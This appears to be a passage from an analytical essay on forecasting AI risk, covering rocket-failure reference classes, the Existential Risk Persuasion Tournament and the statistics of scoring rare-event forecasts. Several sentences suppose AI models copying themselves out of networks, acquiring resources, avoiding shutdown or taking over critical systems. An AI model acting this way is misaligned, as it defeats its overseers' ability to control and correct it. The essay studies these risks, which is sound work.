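| New or modified vehicles from experienced developers, first two flights | 10% (15 of 151) |
| Brand-new vehicles from 2000 to 2013, first flight | 30% (3 of 10) |
| Small launch vehicles, first flight | 36% (4 of 11) |
| Brand-new vehicles from 1990 to 2013, first flight | 50% |

The figures for brand-new vehicles come from Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013), and those for small vehicles come from the Aerospace Corporation, an American research organisation that makes separate predictions for three classes of vehicle. The developers' experience probably explains some of the gap between 10% and the other rates, and the inclusion of modified designs explains some more. Two of the rows cover only ten or eleven flights, so chance could account for much of the rest.

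In 2000 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, proposed a fixed failure probability of 31% for a vehicle's first 15 flights and 10% for the next 15. The estimated risk would have fallen by about two-thirds after the fifteenth flight, regardless of earlier results. A later FAA guide called the proposal rigid and recommended a different method.

Cross and Vesely's own method lets the estimate change with each flight. They start with a separate reference class for each kind of part. For example, first-stage liquid engines caused 2 failures in 203 uses on early flights, and upper-stage liquid engines caused 3 in 148. Combining such rates for a hypothetical vehicle with five liquid engines and two solid motors gives a 13.4% chance of failure on its first flight. This is higher than average because the vehicle has more parts that can fail.

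| Flights so far, all successful | Estimated chance that the next one fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4% |
| 1 | 7.0% |
| 5 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 1.3% |

These estimates match a beta prior equivalent to about 0.15 failures in 1.1 flights. The rocket's own record therefore gets nearly half the weight after one flight and about 90% after ten. Giving the record this much weight so soon makes sense only if rockets differ a great deal, with some having a serious flaw and most having none.

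For parts that have already flown on other vehicles, Cross and Vesely mix two estimates:

*p* = (1 − *f*) × rate for a mature part + *f* × rate for a new part.

This is the same calculation as for an AI system with a 70% chance of being comparable with earlier technologies, and *f* is again a judgement. Giving credit for familiar solid motors, upper-stage engines and most of their steering systems lowers the estimate for the first flight from 13.4% to 9%. Cross and Vesely warn that new technology may fail in ways nobody has seen before, which no class of existing parts would include.

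The new method's estimates aren't tested on rockets that flew after 2017, so the failure of the older predictions is better established than the accuracy of the new method. Still, the record strongly supports predicting how a new system will do from how other systems did when they were new, instead of from the whole class, which mature systems may dominate. For AI, this suggests using the first months of earlier models to predict faults in the next one.

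The analogy weakens after that, because a rocket's eleventh flight is much like its tenth, while a more capable AI model may pose risks that its predecessor could not.

### Superforecasters and AI experts

If reference classes can't settle the risk from AI, one could instead ask people who have forecast other events well. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 *superforecasters*, who had a record of accurate forecasts on mostly short-range questions, and 89 experts on various risks. They forecast alone and in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other. Because nobody could yet score forecasts for 2100, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say, a method called *reciprocal scoring*.

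Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives the median forecasts for human extinction from AI. The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The last column comes from a post-tournament survey that fewer people answered.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 1% |
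| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 6% |

The experts' median forecast for 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain little of this gap. Among respondents to the later survey, the ratio was about nine when the forecasts assumed nothing about AGI and six when they included an assumption about it.

Superforecasters are known for starting from base rates, which probably explains part of the gap, since a forecaster who starts from the record of human survival will start with a low estimate. But the superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at about five times the risk from nuclear weapons, which they put at 0.074%. Nuclear weapons have killed people on a large scale and AI hasn't, so the superforecasters must have relied on something besides past deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor write in AI as Normal Technology that the participants'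 written reasons rarely used quantitative models. Some discussed, for example, whether AI would take over critical systems or look for resources in space instead of on Earth.

The gap may also come from disagreement about how fragile the world is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. The two groups also came from different communities. According to a passage from the report quoted by a reader of the announcement, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common. These differences don't show which group is right, but they mean that the gap isn't a clean comparison between inside and outside views.

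Four months of discussion hardly moved either side. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially when they were unlikely to be proved wrong. They point out that people very worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones. That pattern could also arise without bias, because anyone who thinks the danger will come from systems far more capable than those of 2022 should expect most of the risk to come later.

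In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the short-run questions that had been resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given about a 2% chance, and experts about 9%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which AI systems did in July of that year.

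Narayanan and Kapoor would trust forecasting experts over AI experts, because past research found that people who know a subject well often forecast it worse. The tournament results suggest the opposite, at least for AI progress. But they don't show that the experts' 3% risk estimate is more accurate, because most of the disagreement is about what happens once AGI exists, which the mathematics questions didn't test. The superforecasters' own answers imply that certainty about AGI by 2070 would raise their median risk estimate only to about 1%.

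More recent estimates haven't narrowed the range much. The institute's 2026 panel gave medians of 1% and 5% for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, depending on the pace of AI progress. In 2022 the tournament's medians for a nearly identical question were 0.73% among superforecasters and 5% among AI experts. The comparison is rough because the panels and conditions differ, but four years of rapid progress don't appear to have raised the experts' figures.

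### A disagreement that evidence would barely move

The institute ran a follow-up study to find out why people disagreed, in which 22 people from both sides spent 50 to 100 hours on the question. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director explains that the worried group started at a 25% risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics at 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%.

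Karger thinks the participants understood each other's arguments well, so the gap wasn't a simple misunderstanding. They also agreed about the technology. The chance that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90% according to the sceptics and 88% according to the worried group. The groups put the chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years at 30% and 40%, respectively. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things might go wrong.

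The researchers hoped to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the groups' estimates closer together. The best question would close only about one point of the roughly 25-percentage-point gap on average. One question was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance. If it didn't happen, they would have to lower their estimate only to about 0.09% to be consistent.

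This limits what better reference classes could achieve. Adding ten inventions to a list is unlikely to change the mind of someone who expects so little from new evidence about AI itself. The two sides would first have to agree on how a given record should affect the estimate, which they would have to state to build a hierarchical model.

The form of the question can matter more than the evidence. A reader of the announcement pointed out that in the institute's survey of the public, asking for odds (such as 1 in 1,000) instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the researchers, but that it was probably smaller among tournament participants, who had thought about the topic or were used to probabilities. That seems likely, but nobody in the exchange knew how much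 smaller, and even a tenfold effect would exceed the gap between the superforecasters and the experts.

### Measuring skill at rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show whether someone overestimates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always forecasts the true probability. G does the same, except that it never forecasts below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take to have a 95% chance of seeing from the scores that F is better.

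The number of forecasts needed to detect G's excess caution depends on how much that caution worsens its score. G never gives a probability below ε, which is 0.01. Only one event in 100 has a true probability below 1%, and on those events G is wrong by less than one percentage point. This worsens G's average score per forecast by around ε² under the *logarithmic score*, which penalises forecasters more the less likely they thought the actual outcome was, and by around ε³ under the *Brier score*, which uses the squared error. Luck affects both scores far more, with a variance of about 0.1. Detecting the difference therefore takes around 1/ε⁴, or 100 million, forecasts under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a tendency to overestimate rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

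The best reply is to give both forecasters the same questions. In the original example, F and G predict different events, so F may score worse just because the events were harder. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is above 1%, and that source of luck disappears. The average difference under the logarithmic score is then ε²/4 per question, with a standard deviation of about ε/2. For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, the number of questions must be about

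(1.645 × (ε/2) / (ε²/4))² = (3.29/ε)² ≈ 108,000.

If the organisers can identify events with a true probability below 1%, they can save most of this effort by asking only about those events.

| Design | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each forecaster | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| The same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| The same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

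A thousand questions is a lot for one person but not for a forecasting website. Large errors take fewer questions to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if the 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that. A track record can therefore reveal this fault, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor claim, although they are right that ordinary tournaments seldom do, because they include few rare events.

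The best answer under the logarithmic score is the mean of the probabilities the forecaster considers possible. A decision requires the same figure, so reporting it isn't a bias. The concern that scoring rewards inflated estimates comes from the infinite penalty for giving zero to something that then happens, which makes an uncertain forecaster prefer to err on the high side.

A harder problem is whether forecasting skill carries over from one kind of event to another. If a forecaster answers 1,000 questions about unlikely coups, earthquakes and bankruptcies very accurately, that record is good evidence that they will judge the next coup well. Narayanan and Kapoor compare relying on such a record for AI extinction to trusting an election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The comparison is unfair to people who give detailed reasons for worrying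 about AI, but it is true that accuracy on one kind of event doesn't establish accuracy on another. The superforecasters had excellent records on geopolitics and still gave the mathematics result about a 2% chance.

Reciprocal scoring doesn't solve this problem, because predicting colleagues' answers is a different skill from predicting what AI will do. In the tournament, the fifth of participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk from AI by 2100, 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts. But these groups had only 16 superforecasters and 5 experts. The superforecasters' advantage also came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers.

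The closest available test would use unlikely events involving AI that could happen within a year or two, such as a model copying itself out of a company's network or an accident that costs over a billion dollars. Several hundred such questions could be used to compare forecasters who start from broad classes with those who rely on the latest models or on detailed arguments about how AI works. Many of the questions would depend on the same developments, so they would provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions. Better results would justify some trust in an approach's forecasts of accidents over the next year, but less in its forecasts about a system that nobody has built.
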